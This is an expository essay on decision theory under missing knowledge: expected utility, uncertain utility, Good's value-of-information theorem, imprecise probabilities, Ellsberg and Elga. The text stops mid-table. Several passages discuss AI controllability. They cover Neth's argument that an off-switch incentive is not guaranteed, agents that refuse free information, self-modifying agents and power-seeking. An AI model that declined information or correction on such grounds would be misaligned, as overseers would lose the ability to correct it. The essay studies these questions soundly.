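# Choosing without full knowledge of the world or of one's own utility

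## Expected utility and the two kinds of missing knowledge

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. The agent is usually a person, but economists also apply the theory to firms, and computer scientists to programs. The standard form, expected utility theory, requires a probability for each way the world might be and a utility function, which measures numerically how good each outcome is for the agent. An agent with both can score every option and choose the highest-scoring one.

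Agents often lack either the probabilities or the utilities needed to calculate expected utility. A mountaineer may be unable to justify any particular probability of a storm, and a student choosing a career may not know which of two lives she would find better. Economists and philosophers have worked on both problems for decades, and computer scientists have since encountered them in programs that act on people's behalf or rewrite their own code. Most of this work adjusts or extends the theory for the case in which both probabilities and utilities are known.

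### A walk in doubtful weather

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the complete case with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a stroll. The rows of the table below are her acts. The columns are states of the world, which she cannot control, and each cell holds an outcome with an illustrative utility.

| | No rain (probability 0.6) | Rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
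|---|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable: 10 | miserable and wet: 0 | 6 |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable: 7 | comfortable: 7 | 7 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and taking it has a utility of 7 whether or not it rains, so she should take it. The two acts have equal expected utility when the chance of rain is 0.3. She can therefore choose well without knowing the exact chance of rain, as long as she knows whether it is above or below 0.3.

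The 7 can be justified by measuring utility with lotteries, as Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did later. With the worst outcome set at 0 and the best at 10, the walker looks for the gamble between them that she likes exactly as much as a comfortable stroll for certain. If that gamble has a 70 percent chance of the best outcome, the comfortable stroll gets a 7. The zero and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility in the table by 4 and adding 1 changes the acts' scores to 25 and 29 but keeps their order. A mere ranking of the three outcomes, however, is not enough to choose between the acts. Lowering the 7 to a 5 leaves the ranking unchanged, but now she should leave the umbrella at home.

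### What the two theorems prove

Why average at all? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered by starting from preferences between lotteries and imposing four conditions on them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
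- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with some third lottery.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The function summarises preferences the agent already has, so the agent need not calculate anything.

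Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in a casino. In 1954, Leonard Savage instead derived both a utility function and a single probability function from six axioms about an agent's preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state. Preferences between bets can reveal beliefs. For example, if the walker can stake the same prize on rain or on no rain and prefers to stake it on no rain, she evidently thinks no rain is more likely. One of Savage's axioms guarantees that the size of the prize doesn't affect this comparison, and another that the weather doesn't affect which outcomes she prefers.

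Both theorems assume complete preferences. Completeness is the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and, together with transitivity, makes up Savage's first axiom. Continuity also depends on it, because if the agent cannot compare B with a whole range of gambles, there may be no gamble exactly as good as B. Completeness is especially demanding in Savage's theory, because his agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including "acts" that nobody could perform, such as one that produces a miserable wet stroll in dry weather. Savage also infers an agent's beliefs from its preferences, so an agent with gaps in its preferences between bets will also have gaps in its view of which events are likelier, and will lack a single probability function as well as a single utility function.

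Whether a rational agent must have complete preferences depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists identify preference with choice, which makes preferences automatically complete, since the agent must pick something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement, which makes the completeness axiom much less obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Someone might have no view on which is better without making any mistake. Richard Jeffrey proposed a weaker requirement, which most decision theorists now accept. An agent's preferences may have gaps, but it must be possible to fill them without violating the other axioms.

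The best-known objection to independence is a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953. In a later version with smaller stakes, many people would take $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66 percent chance of $2,400 removed from both sides, so no utility function fits both choices. But these people know the probabilities, and they may also know how much they want the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates the theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm", which is the rule for combining them. Allais's objection is to the aggregation norm, while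 missing knowledge concerns the utility and probability functions.

### Gaps about the world and gaps about utility

Choosing is easiest when the probabilities are known. Economists call this choice under risk, and Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, extends the term to an agent who merely deems it suitable to act as if she knew the probabilities. Outside the casino, treating probabilities as known is often hard to justify. Even a mountaineer with excellent weather statistics has to judge whether they apply to her mountain today. Savage's theory allows for that judgement, as long as it results in a single probability.

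The evidence may not support a single probability. Suppose the walker's evidence about rain is compatible with any probability from 0.2 to 0.5. A set of probability functions, one for each figure, then describes her belief better than any single function could. Philosophers call such a belief an imprecise probability. Her range includes the break-even point of 0.3. Probabilities above that point favour taking the umbrella and those below it favour going without, so the rule of maximising expected utility does not determine which she should choose.

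A misspecified model is harder to notice, because the agent using it can still have a precise estimate. Suppose the walker assumes that every day has the same chance of rain, independent of the other days, and estimates that chance from her diary. In fact, the rain comes in week-long spells. More diary entries will make her more confident in her estimate, but the chance of rain is her model's only parameter, and no value of it reproduces the spells. Her estimate could match the average over the year and still be badly wrong on almost every day.

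When someone is unaware of a possibility, the table lacks a column for it. If it has never occurred to the walker that the river might flood the path, the flood gets no probability. She can do nothing about the omission while deciding unless she suspects that something is missing. If she does, she can set aside some probability for "something I have not thought of" and form a rough view of how bad it would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Grant and Quiggin with the proposal that she form this view by extrapolating from past occasions when she became aware of something she had not thought of before.

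It is easy to confuse two gaps concerning utility: uncertain utility and incomplete preferences. An agent with uncertain utility has a definite utility function but does not know which one, and assigns probabilities to the candidates. An agent with incomplete preferences has neither a preference nor indifference between some pairs of options. The first agent is missing a fact about itself or the person it serves, while for the second there may be no fact to find, and evidence may not help.

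*Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) uses cases of gradual change to argue that people can be unsure of their own preferences. Someone whose preference slowly shifts from one option to another may reasonably be unsure, at some points along the way, which she now prefers. The paper concludes that uncertainty about worldly facts and uncertainty about preferences should play the same role in a decision. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, also treat the two together, calling them epistemic and axiological uncertainty, and observe that axiological uncertainty has had far less formal study.

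### Choosing with an unknown utility function

A traveller must book one holiday. She thinks it 60 percent likely that she is a mountain person and 40 percent likely that she is a sea person, and she cannot find out before she books.

| | Mountain person (probability 0.6) | Sea person (probability 0.4) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Sea | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Town | 7 | 7 | 7 |

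The first and last rows have the same numbers as the umbrella table, with taste in place of weather. She should book the town, although a mountain person and a sea person would each rank it second. If she acted on her most likely taste, she would book the mountains, for an average of 6. Following the most likely taste does even worse when that preference is weak and the less likely one is strong. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* raises this possibility for a woman deciding whether to have another child.

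The general result takes two lines. Let the candidate utility functions be u₁, …, uₙ with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, and let p(s) be the probability of state s. An act a leads to outcome a(s) in state s. Its expected utility, over both kinds of uncertainty, is

EU(a) = Σᵢ qᵢ Σₛ p(s) uᵢ(a(s)) = Σₛ p(s) [Σᵢ qᵢ uᵢ(a(s))].

The second step only changes the order of addition. The expression in square brackets is an ordinary utility function, the probability-weighted average of the candidates. So if the agent can't learn anything before it chooses, it should act as if that average were its known utility.

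The result assumes that the agent's taste does not depend on the state of the world or on the act. If people tend to discover a love of the sea in hot summers, for example, the weights have to differ from state to state. The candidate utility functions must also share a scale. Boutilier (2003), who studied programs that choose for a user whose utility function they do not fully know, warned that the answer is sensitive to how one represents each function, and finding a common scale is itself a problem. There is also more than one way to take an average. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* compares four theories that take expectations over competing valuations but differ in their verdicts and attitudes to risk. The derivation above assumes that utility is the thing to average, for doubt about the weather and doubt about taste alike.

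Now suppose the traveller takes two holidays, this year and next, and one visit to the mountains will show her which kind of person she is. If she goes to the town twice, she gets 14. If she goes to the mountains first, she expects only 6 this year, but next year she can pick her true favourite and get 10, for a total of 16. She does better to start with the mountains, even though they looked worse on average.

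An agent whose utility was the averaged function would still go to the town twice, since it would have nothing to discover about its tastes. The uncertain agent and this agent make the same choices only if the uncertainty lasts past the final choice. The plan "mountains first, then whichever suits me" has different outcomes for a mountain person and a sea person, so there is no fixed outcome whose utilities one could average before considering the plan.

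Some work on artificial agents has the same structure. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that acts for a while before learning its true reward function (the numerical score that defines its task). If only the reward from this first phase counts, the best policy maximises the average reward over the possible reward functions. If later reward counts too, the best policy balances the reward the agent collects before learning its true reward function against the reward it can still collect afterwards. If the agent has the same chance p of learning the function at every step, the expected wait is 1/p steps, and one can compute the best policy for the waiting period by solving an ordinary planning problem.

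### Why free information never hurts, and when it can

The traveller learned by taking a holiday that she might not enjoy, but some information is free. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that meets certain conditions. Ramsey had already proved that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published long after his death. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a neglected forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

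Suppose the walker in the umbrella example gets a free forecast that is right 80 percent of the time in both dry and wet weather. With probability 0.56 she will hear "dry". The chance of rain then drops to about 0.14, and she should leave the umbrella at home, for an expected utility of about 8.6. With probability 0.44 she will hear "wet", take the umbrella and get 7. Her average over the two forecasts is 7.88, compared with 7 if she decides without the forecast, so the value of the information is 0.88. A forecast that was right only 55 percent of the time would neither help nor harm her, because even after hearing "dry" she would put the chance of rain at 0.35 and still take the umbrella.

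The proof generalises this. Take the act f that is best on present beliefs. Whatever the agent learns, f is still available, so the best act in the light of the new evidence must be at least as good, by the agent's new beliefs, as f is. Average that comparison over everything the agent might learn. The conditional expected utilities of f average out to its present expected utility, and so

Σ p(E) × (best expected utility given E) ≥ best expected utility now,

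where E runs over the possible pieces of evidence. The inequality is strict if some piece of evidence would make the agent switch to a better act. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the argument to evidence that is itself uncertain, as when the walker half hears the forecast through a wall.

If a taste is a definite but unknown fact, the theorem also covers it. A traveller who could learn her taste for free before a single holiday would expect 10 instead of 7. London and Mohseni go further and consider agents who still need to work out their values. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they notice that "divide it" could mean several different things, including giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker. Their formal result for a single agent assumes that the agent's present valuation of an act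 equals its expected valuation after reflection, and that reflection might reveal a difference in value between finer versions of the act. Suppose an agent values an act at 5 and expects reflection to split it into a version worth 8 and a version worth 2, without knowing which will be which. The average is still 5, but after reflecting the agent can choose the version worth 8. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to reflect in this way has positive expected utility.

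*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines the conditions for Good's conclusion because some proposals for controllable AI rely on a machine having an incentive to learn what people want.

The agent must be an expected-utility maximiser. In Lara Buchak's rival theory, an agent may give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent can have reason to avoid evidence because it is sometimes misleading. If the walker follows the 80 percent forecast, there is an 8 percent chance that she hears "dry", leaves the umbrella and gets soaked. If she doesn't listen to the forecast, she takes the umbrella and never gets soaked. Somebody who cares enough about the worst case might therefore prefer not to hear the forecast.

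Getting the information must also take no money, time or other resources, and it must leave the agent's options and utility function unchanged. If the walker had to spend an hour getting the forecast, the lost time could easily outweigh a gain of 0.88.

Finally, the agent must be certain that it will update by conditionalization, meaning that when it learns E, its new probability for any claim will be its old probability for that claim given E. It must be just as certain that it will then choose the best act. Suppose the walker might muddle the forecast and do the opposite of what it warrants. If she did, her expected utility would be 5.12. Once the chance of a muddle exceeds about 32 percent, she does better not to listen. Neth reports that for any non-zero probability of failing to conditionalize, there is some situation in which maximising expected utility means turning down free information.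 He doubts that any real machine could be certain that it will conditionalize, since exact conditionalization is computationally intractable and a physical system can always malfunction.

London and Mohseni note that the guarantee also requires that the agent's acts not alter the probabilities of the states, and that information can do harm when other people react to the agent's having it. For example, a negotiator whose rival knows she has seen the accounts may get a worse offer than one who has not seen them. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the fault in the proof's presuppositions. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the guarantee also does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires.

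Homer's Ulysses is an early case of someone who could not count on his later self. He would most like to sail past the sirens unbound, hear them sing and go home, but he predicts that after hearing them he will want to stay on their island for ever. He gives up nothing to hear the song, but hearing it would change what he wants, so Good's conditions do not hold. He has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot later choose to stay.

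A self-modifying agent, which can change its own decision procedure, beliefs or utility function, faces a version of this problem at every change because it must use its present knowledge to choose its successor. An error about the world or its own utility can then do more damage than one bad choice, because the successor will make all later choices, including the choice of the next successor.

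## A bettor who cannot name a probability

A bettor can know what a prize is worth to her and still be unable to put a probability on winning it. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the bettor does not know. Someone will draw one ball at random. The bettor first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between the two lower bets in the table.

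| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. If these people maximise expected utility, their first choice means that r > b, and their second means that r + y < b + y, so r < b. No probabilities satisfy both, and since $100 and nothing are the only prizes, changing the utility of money does not remove the contradiction.

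The choices break Savage's sure-thing principle. If two acts pay the same in some state, the size of that payment should make no difference to the choice between them. Here, the two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow. Allais's gamblers broke a similar rule, but they knew every probability, while Ellsberg's bettor knows only some. A bet on red gives her a 1/3 chance of winning, and a bet on black or yellow gives her a 2/3 chance. With a bet on black, her chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Ellsberg called this lack of good information about likelihoods "ambiguity" and thought people were avoiding it.

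He had collected his answers informally. Several people, including Savage, kept to their choices after reconsidering them in light of the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that many later experiments found the same pattern, though some suggest it is rarer than researchers usually assume. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the pattern differently. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often has an advantage, so people may be suspicious of bets on the urn too. A suspicious bettor could make Ellsberg's choices even with precise probabilities. But if suspicion is the whole explanation, a bettor who is certain that nobody rigged the urn has no good reason to make them. Moscati's *Ellsberg 1961* (2024) surveys the large experimental and theoretical literature that followed.

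### A set of probabilities in place of one

Suppose the bettor's belief is a set of probability functions. Each function gives red a probability of 1/3, black some number x between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − x. The expected value of the bet on red is $33.33, and that of the bet on black ranges from $0 to $66.67. The expected value of the bet on "red or yellow" ranges from $33.33 to $100, and that of the bet on "black or yellow" is $66.67. If she judges each bet by its lowest expected value, she prefers red to black, because $33.33 is more than $0, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because $66.67 is more than $33.33. No single probability function could explain both preferences.

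One can picture the set as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The bettor's range for each colour leaves out some of what the committee believes. The members' probabilities for black and for yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but every member's probabilities for the two add up to 2/3, so a bet on "black or yellow" has a precise value.

The set also cannot be just a list of guesses at a probability that she really has. If she had a definite probability for black but could not tell what it was, Ellsberg's choices would still be a mistake, because they are inconsistent with every candidate probability. Katie Steele makes this point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The bettor cannot assign weights to the different values of x and average over them either. If she thought all the values equally likely, black would have an average probability of 1/3, and she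 should be indifferent in both choices.

### Rules for choosing with a set

When the same option is best under every function in the set, the bettor should take it. The rules differ over what she should do when the best option depends on the function. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several of these rules using a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. The bettor must take one of six gambles. The names and the last column of the table are additions to his example.

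| Gamble | If heads | If tails | Expected value at 0.28 | Expected value at 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
| Tails bet | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Spread bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| Fixed sum | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |
| Tails-leaning bet | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Penalty bet | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.95 |

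Under **maxmin expected utility**, the rule that fitted the urn example, the bettor finds each gamble's lowest expected value across her set of probabilities and takes the gamble whose lowest value is highest. Here she takes the fixed sum, since every other gamble could have an expected value below 2.35. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule an axiomatic foundation in 1989.

**E-admissibility**, which Isaac Levi championed, allows any gamble that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. The tails bet is best when the chance of heads is below 2/5, the spread bet between 2/5 and 2/3, and the heads bet above 2/3. The fixed sum is never best. Even at 2/5, where the best alternative has its lowest expected value, the tails bet and the spread bet are each worth 2.40, more than the fixed sum. E-admissibility therefore rules out the only gamble that a maxmin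 bettor would take.

**Maximality**, a rule associated with the statistician Peter Walley, forbids a gamble only if a single alternative beats it under every probability in the set. It forbids the penalty bet, which the heads bet always beats, and the tails-leaning bet, which the fixed sum always beats. It permits the fixed sum because, although some gamble beats it at each probability, no single gamble beats it at all of them.

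**Bewley's rule**, named after the economist Truman Bewley, uses the same unanimous comparison and adds that the bettor keeps what she has unless every probability in her set favours a change. If she starts with the penalty bet, she swaps it for the heads bet. If she starts with the heads bet, the tails bet, the spread bet or the fixed sum, she keeps it. Two bettors with the same beliefs and tastes can therefore end up with different gambles if they started with different ones.

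Under **minimax regret**, a gamble's regret is how far it falls short of the best one available. At a 0.28 chance of heads the tails bet is best, at 2.88, so the spread bet has a regret of 0.60. The bettor finds each gamble's largest regret across the set of probabilities and takes the gamble for which it is smallest. That is again the fixed sum, at 0.53. If the tails bet is withdrawn, the largest regret of the spread bet drops to 0.10 and that of the fixed sum only to 0.45, so she should switch to the spread bet, even though she was not going to take the tails bet anyway. A maxmin bettor would stay with the fixed sum. Ellsberg observed that people who minimise regret violate the axiom of complete ordering but can't violate the sure-thing principle. The rule therefore cannot explain the choices people make in his urn example, where it makes the bettor indifferent in both choices.

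Troffaes leans towards E-admissibility over maximality because of an argument about randomised choice. If the bettor takes the tails bet with probability 0.2 and the spread bet with probability 0.8, her expected value is 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails. That is more than the fixed sum, which makes it hard to defend maximality, since it allows the fixed sum. The argument assumes that she can randomise and is willing to judge the mixture by its average. The two rules agree if the options include every such mixture, or if there are only two options.

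Another advantage of both rules is that the bettor's list of permitted options shrinks or stays the same as her set of probabilities narrows. Maxmin usually gives a single answer even when she is totally ignorant. That is convenient if she must act, but her choice is then weak evidence of how much she knows.

### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga thinks that no such rule can save imprecise beliefs. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) begins with a case that seems to call for them. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? A natural answer is a range, such as 0.1 to 0.8. Now suppose the bettor has that range for a claim H. Someone offers her bet A and, immediately after she has answered, bet B. She knows that both offers are coming and that she will learn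 nothing about H in between. She cares only about money and values each dollar equally.

| | If H | If not H | Expected value at 0.1 | Expected value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accepting both bets gives her 5 for certain, so if she refuses both, she gives up a gain she could have foreseen. A bettor with a precise probability never refuses both, because she accepts A if her probability for H is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions. A maxmin bettor who considers each bet alone refuses A because its expected value could be as low as −5, and then refuses B because its expected value could be as low as −7.5. Under Bewley's rule, a bettor whose status quo is to hold no bets also refuses both. E-admissibility and maximality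 allow her to accept or refuse each bet, so she may refuse both.

Minimax regret does better here. Accepting A could cost her 5 compared with refusing it, but refusing could cost her 12.5, so she accepts. She also accepts B, because accepting could cost her 7.5 and refusing could cost her 10. But for a single bet on H that she can take or leave, minimax regret gives the same answer as using 0.45, the midpoint of her range. Elga has a separate objection to the midpoint rule, which makes a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste worth exactly $45 to her. If her evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 0.45, it is odd for it to support a price of exactly $45.

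### Looking ahead and keeping to a plan

The case against maxmin depends on the bettor ignoring A when she decides whether to accept B. Suppose instead that she looks ahead and counts the bets she already holds. If she accepts A, she will accept B too, because B would then guarantee her 5, while refusing it would leave her with a bet that could be worth −5. If she refuses A, she will later refuse B and end with nothing. She therefore accepts A, since 5 is better than 0. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maxmin against Elga, and Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, also replies to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits both replies with showing that a rule for imprecise beliefs can forbid refusing both bets, which Elga had claimed no rule could do, and notes that he has acknowledged their point in an erratum.

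Looking ahead does not stop a bettor who follows E-admissibility or maximality from refusing both bets. At the start she can see that accepting both beats refusing both by 5, whatever the probability of H. But once she has refused A, she can only choose between B and nothing, and either is permissible.

She could avoid the waste if her first choice changed her beliefs. On this proposal, refusing A narrows her range for H to between 0.6 and 0.8, which makes B attractive. Elga objects that she would be changing her mind about H without new evidence. A person unsure about rain may reasonably put on either a poncho or a suede jacket. If her choice narrowed her beliefs, putting on the poncho would make her confident of rain, and putting on the jacket would make her confident of dry weather. The objection seems decisive against the proposal as an account of belief.

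She could also avoid refusing both bets without changing her beliefs, by forming a plan to accept B when she refuses A and then keeping to it. Under a related proposal, rationality applies to whole sequences of choices, so she may refuse either bet but not one after the other. Elga answers both proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very wide range of probabilities for rain. He compares a situation where she has just refused A with one where she was never offered it. Her beliefs about rain are the same in both, and so are the monetary consequences of accepting or refusing B. Elga argues that rationality therefore can't require her to accept B in the first situation and leave her free to refuse it in the second, and that a rule against breaking plans has no basis if breaking one doesn't bother her.

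Sally's case assumes that only the consequences still ahead of her can matter. An expected-utility maximiser loses nothing by accepting that assumption, at least in cases like this one, because she will still prefer the plan she preferred at the start. Sally can lose 5 by accepting it. Defenders of "resolute choice", the view that an agent should sometimes carry out a plan that no longer serves her present desires, think such losses are reason enough to keep to plans. Elga disagrees, though he concedes that he cannot do the debate justice in a footnote. Sally could avoid the loss by choosing one probability from her range at the outset and using it for every bet, without believing it any more than the others. Unlike the midpoint rule, this would leave her free to price the toothpaste ticket anywhere between $10 and $80. It would also stop her making Ellsberg's choices, which no single probability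 supports.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that one can evade Elga's argument by treating imprecise belief as a kind of vagueness. Suppose it is vague which precise probability the bettor has, much as it is vague how few hairs make a man bald. On every candidate probability, she should accept at least one of the bets, so it is natural to conclude that she definitely should, even if it is not definite which one. But Ellsberg's choices are also wrong on every candidate probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar difficulty for three other decision theories proposed since Elga's article. Seamus Bradley argues that these theories cannot easily accommodate a version of Ellsberg's case.

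Others deny that refusing both bets is irrational. Levi accepted that his rule could permit refusing both, because he saw no obligation to use the same probability in two separate decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at certain odds, and replied that "cowards may be rational". Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, hold that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people can choose rationally with imprecise beliefs. They add that his argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable. This is a good reason to doubt that the two bets reveal a defect in belief itself, but a bettor who refuses both still gives up a guaranteed gain of 5.

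The argument still has supporters. In July 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum about how to do the most good, summarised it under Elga's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. The poster uses it to dismiss a recent claim that unawareness leaves altruists with no impartial reason to prefer any action to another, since that claim requires imprecise probabilities. Elga's erratum and the replies to him make his two-bet argument a weak basis for that dismissal.

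### When learning widens the range

New evidence can make an imprecise belief less precise, an effect called dilation. Roger White's example uses a fair coin. Suppose the bettor gives some claim X a probability between 0.1 and 0.8, and a friend knows whether X is true. The friend writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, paints over the original markings, and tosses the coin. The bettor can see which label lands face up, but not whether it is on the heads side.

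Before she looks, the chance of heads is exactly 1/2. Suppose she then sees "X". The label "X" is on the heads side if X is true and on the tails side if it is false, so for each probability function p in her set,

p(heads, given "X" up) = ½p(X) / [½p(X) + ½(1 − p(X))] = p(X).

Her probability for heads now runs from 0.1 to 0.8. If she sees "not X" instead, her probability for heads is 1 − p(X), which runs from 0.2 to 0.9. Her precise belief has become a wide range, and she knew in advance that this would happen whichever label she saw. In White's original version, she knows nothing about X, and her probability for heads widens to run from 0 to 1.

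White thinks this shows that something is wrong with imprecise beliefs, because if the bettor already knows that she will soon have a wide range for heads, she should have it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that a range is a poor summary of a set. In White's version, the bettor ends up with the same range whether she sees "X" or "not X", but with a different set. After seeing "X" she is certain that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, and after seeing "not X" she is certain that it landed heads if and only if X is false. Each member of the committee has updated correctly, and they disagree about heads only because they already disagreed about X.

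That defends dilation as a way of learning, but dilation can still lead to bad choices. Suppose a bet pays 10 on heads and loses 8 on tails. Before looking at the coin, the bettor values the bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 and accepts. Its lowest expected value falls to −6.2 if she sees "X" and to −4.4 if she sees "not X". A maxmin bettor would refuse the bet in either case and end up with nothing. If she foresees this, she will decline to look at the coin, even for free, and would pay up to 1 to keep it covered.

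Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility, fails here at the averaging step. Under any single function in the set, the values of the bet after the two labels average out to 1, but the lowest values, −6.2 and −4.4, don't because they come from different functions. The lowest value after "X" comes from the function that gives X a probability of 0.1, and the lowest after "not X" comes from the one that gives it 0.8. In later work cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bradley and Steele suggest that part of Good's result can still hold for imprecise beliefs.

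The bettor could also avoid the problem by keeping to a plan. Before she looks, the plan "look, then take the bet whatever I see" is worth 1 under every function in her set, so looking does her no harm if she can count on herself to follow the plan. Betting only after "X" could be worth as little as −3.1, and betting only after "not X" as little as −2.2. A maxmin bettor would therefore choose the plan to bet regardless, but without a commitment she would abandon it as soon as she saw the coin.

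In other cases learning has too little effect, which makes the widest possible range of probabilities a poor starting point for a bettor who hopes to learn. Suppose she hears a report that is twice as likely if H is true as if it is false. A range of 0.1 to 0.8 moves up to about 0.18 to 0.89. But a range of 0 to 1 stays the same, because the probabilities 0 and 1 cannot move and the ones in between still fill the gap. Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and pointed out that a slightly narrower starting set can lead to reasonable conclusions.

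### Whether to build a worst-case agent

The same questions arise for someone designing a machine to make decisions. Dennis (2023), in *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, considers an AI designer who has to describe a task that is too complicated to write down in full. The designer maximises expected utility and wants the description whose solution will work best on the real task. In Dennis's example, an instruction close to "maximise worst-case utility" is practically unavoidable, because a description with explicit probabilities would need an impractical amount of detail. So the best choice for a designer with precise probabilities may be an agent that does not maximise expected utility. The worst-case rule is useful in this example because it is a short instruction, which doesn't imply that the worst case deserves special weight for its own sake.

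How well such a rule works depends on which cases it covers. Dennis reports experiments in which programs learned to solve mazes. In one method, an adversary program placed the obstacles to make the learner's score as low as possible. It could do this by blocking every route to the goal, and a learner cannot improve in a maze that has no solution. In the other method, the adversary placed them to maximise the gap between the learner's score and that of a second learner, which is an estimate of the learner's regret. An impossible maze produces no gap, so this adversary had to find mazes that were hard but solvable.

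Dennis then tested the learners on new mazes, with ten trials for each of five training runs. As the mazes got harder, only the regret-trained learners could still solve them. In a simulated hopping robot, regret training also handled changes in mass and applied force better than worst-case training did. These results are about training methods rather than a bettor choosing from a fixed list of gambles, but they illustrate a general weakness of maxmin. If one possibility is so bad that every option does equally badly in it, the rule gives no reason to prefer one option to another.

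A worst-case agent might also avoid information, as the maxmin bettor did with the coin. Neth raises this as a problem for machines meant to learn what people want, and points to proposals for using imprecise probabilities in AI, including an ambiguity-averse decision rule for autonomous security systems. A referee suggested that if such designs create significant risk, perhaps nobody should build them. Neth calls this reasonable but thinks it would have a significant drawback, because many people are averse to ambiguity and might want machines that act for them to be so too.

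## A consumer who does not yet know her own tastes

Ellsberg's bettor knew what $100 was worth to her and lacked only the odds. Someone ordering an unfamiliar dish can be unsure how much she will enjoy it even when she knows exactly what she will be served. Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, remarked that an organism does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some.

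Decision theory usually lets new information change a person's probabilities but not her utilities, as the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot point out in *Adaptive Utility* (1987). In 1975 they had proposed that she could learn about her own utilities in the same way she learns about the world. She starts with several candidate utility functions and a probability for each. When she tries something, her satisfaction is evidence about which candidate is correct, and she updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem. Houlding, in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008), labels each candidate with a "state of mind" and calls an option's average utility across the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, its adaptive utility. The theory assumes that her true tastes stay fixed while her beliefs about them change.

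### One meal or several

Suppose a familiar food gives her a utility of 0.6. A new food will give her 1 if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't, and she thinks the two equally likely. If she is choosing a single meal, the familiar food is better, because the new one has an expected utility of 0.5. If she is choosing two meals, and one taste is enough to tell her whether she likes the new food, she has three plans worth comparing.

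| Plan | First meal | Second meal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar food twice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
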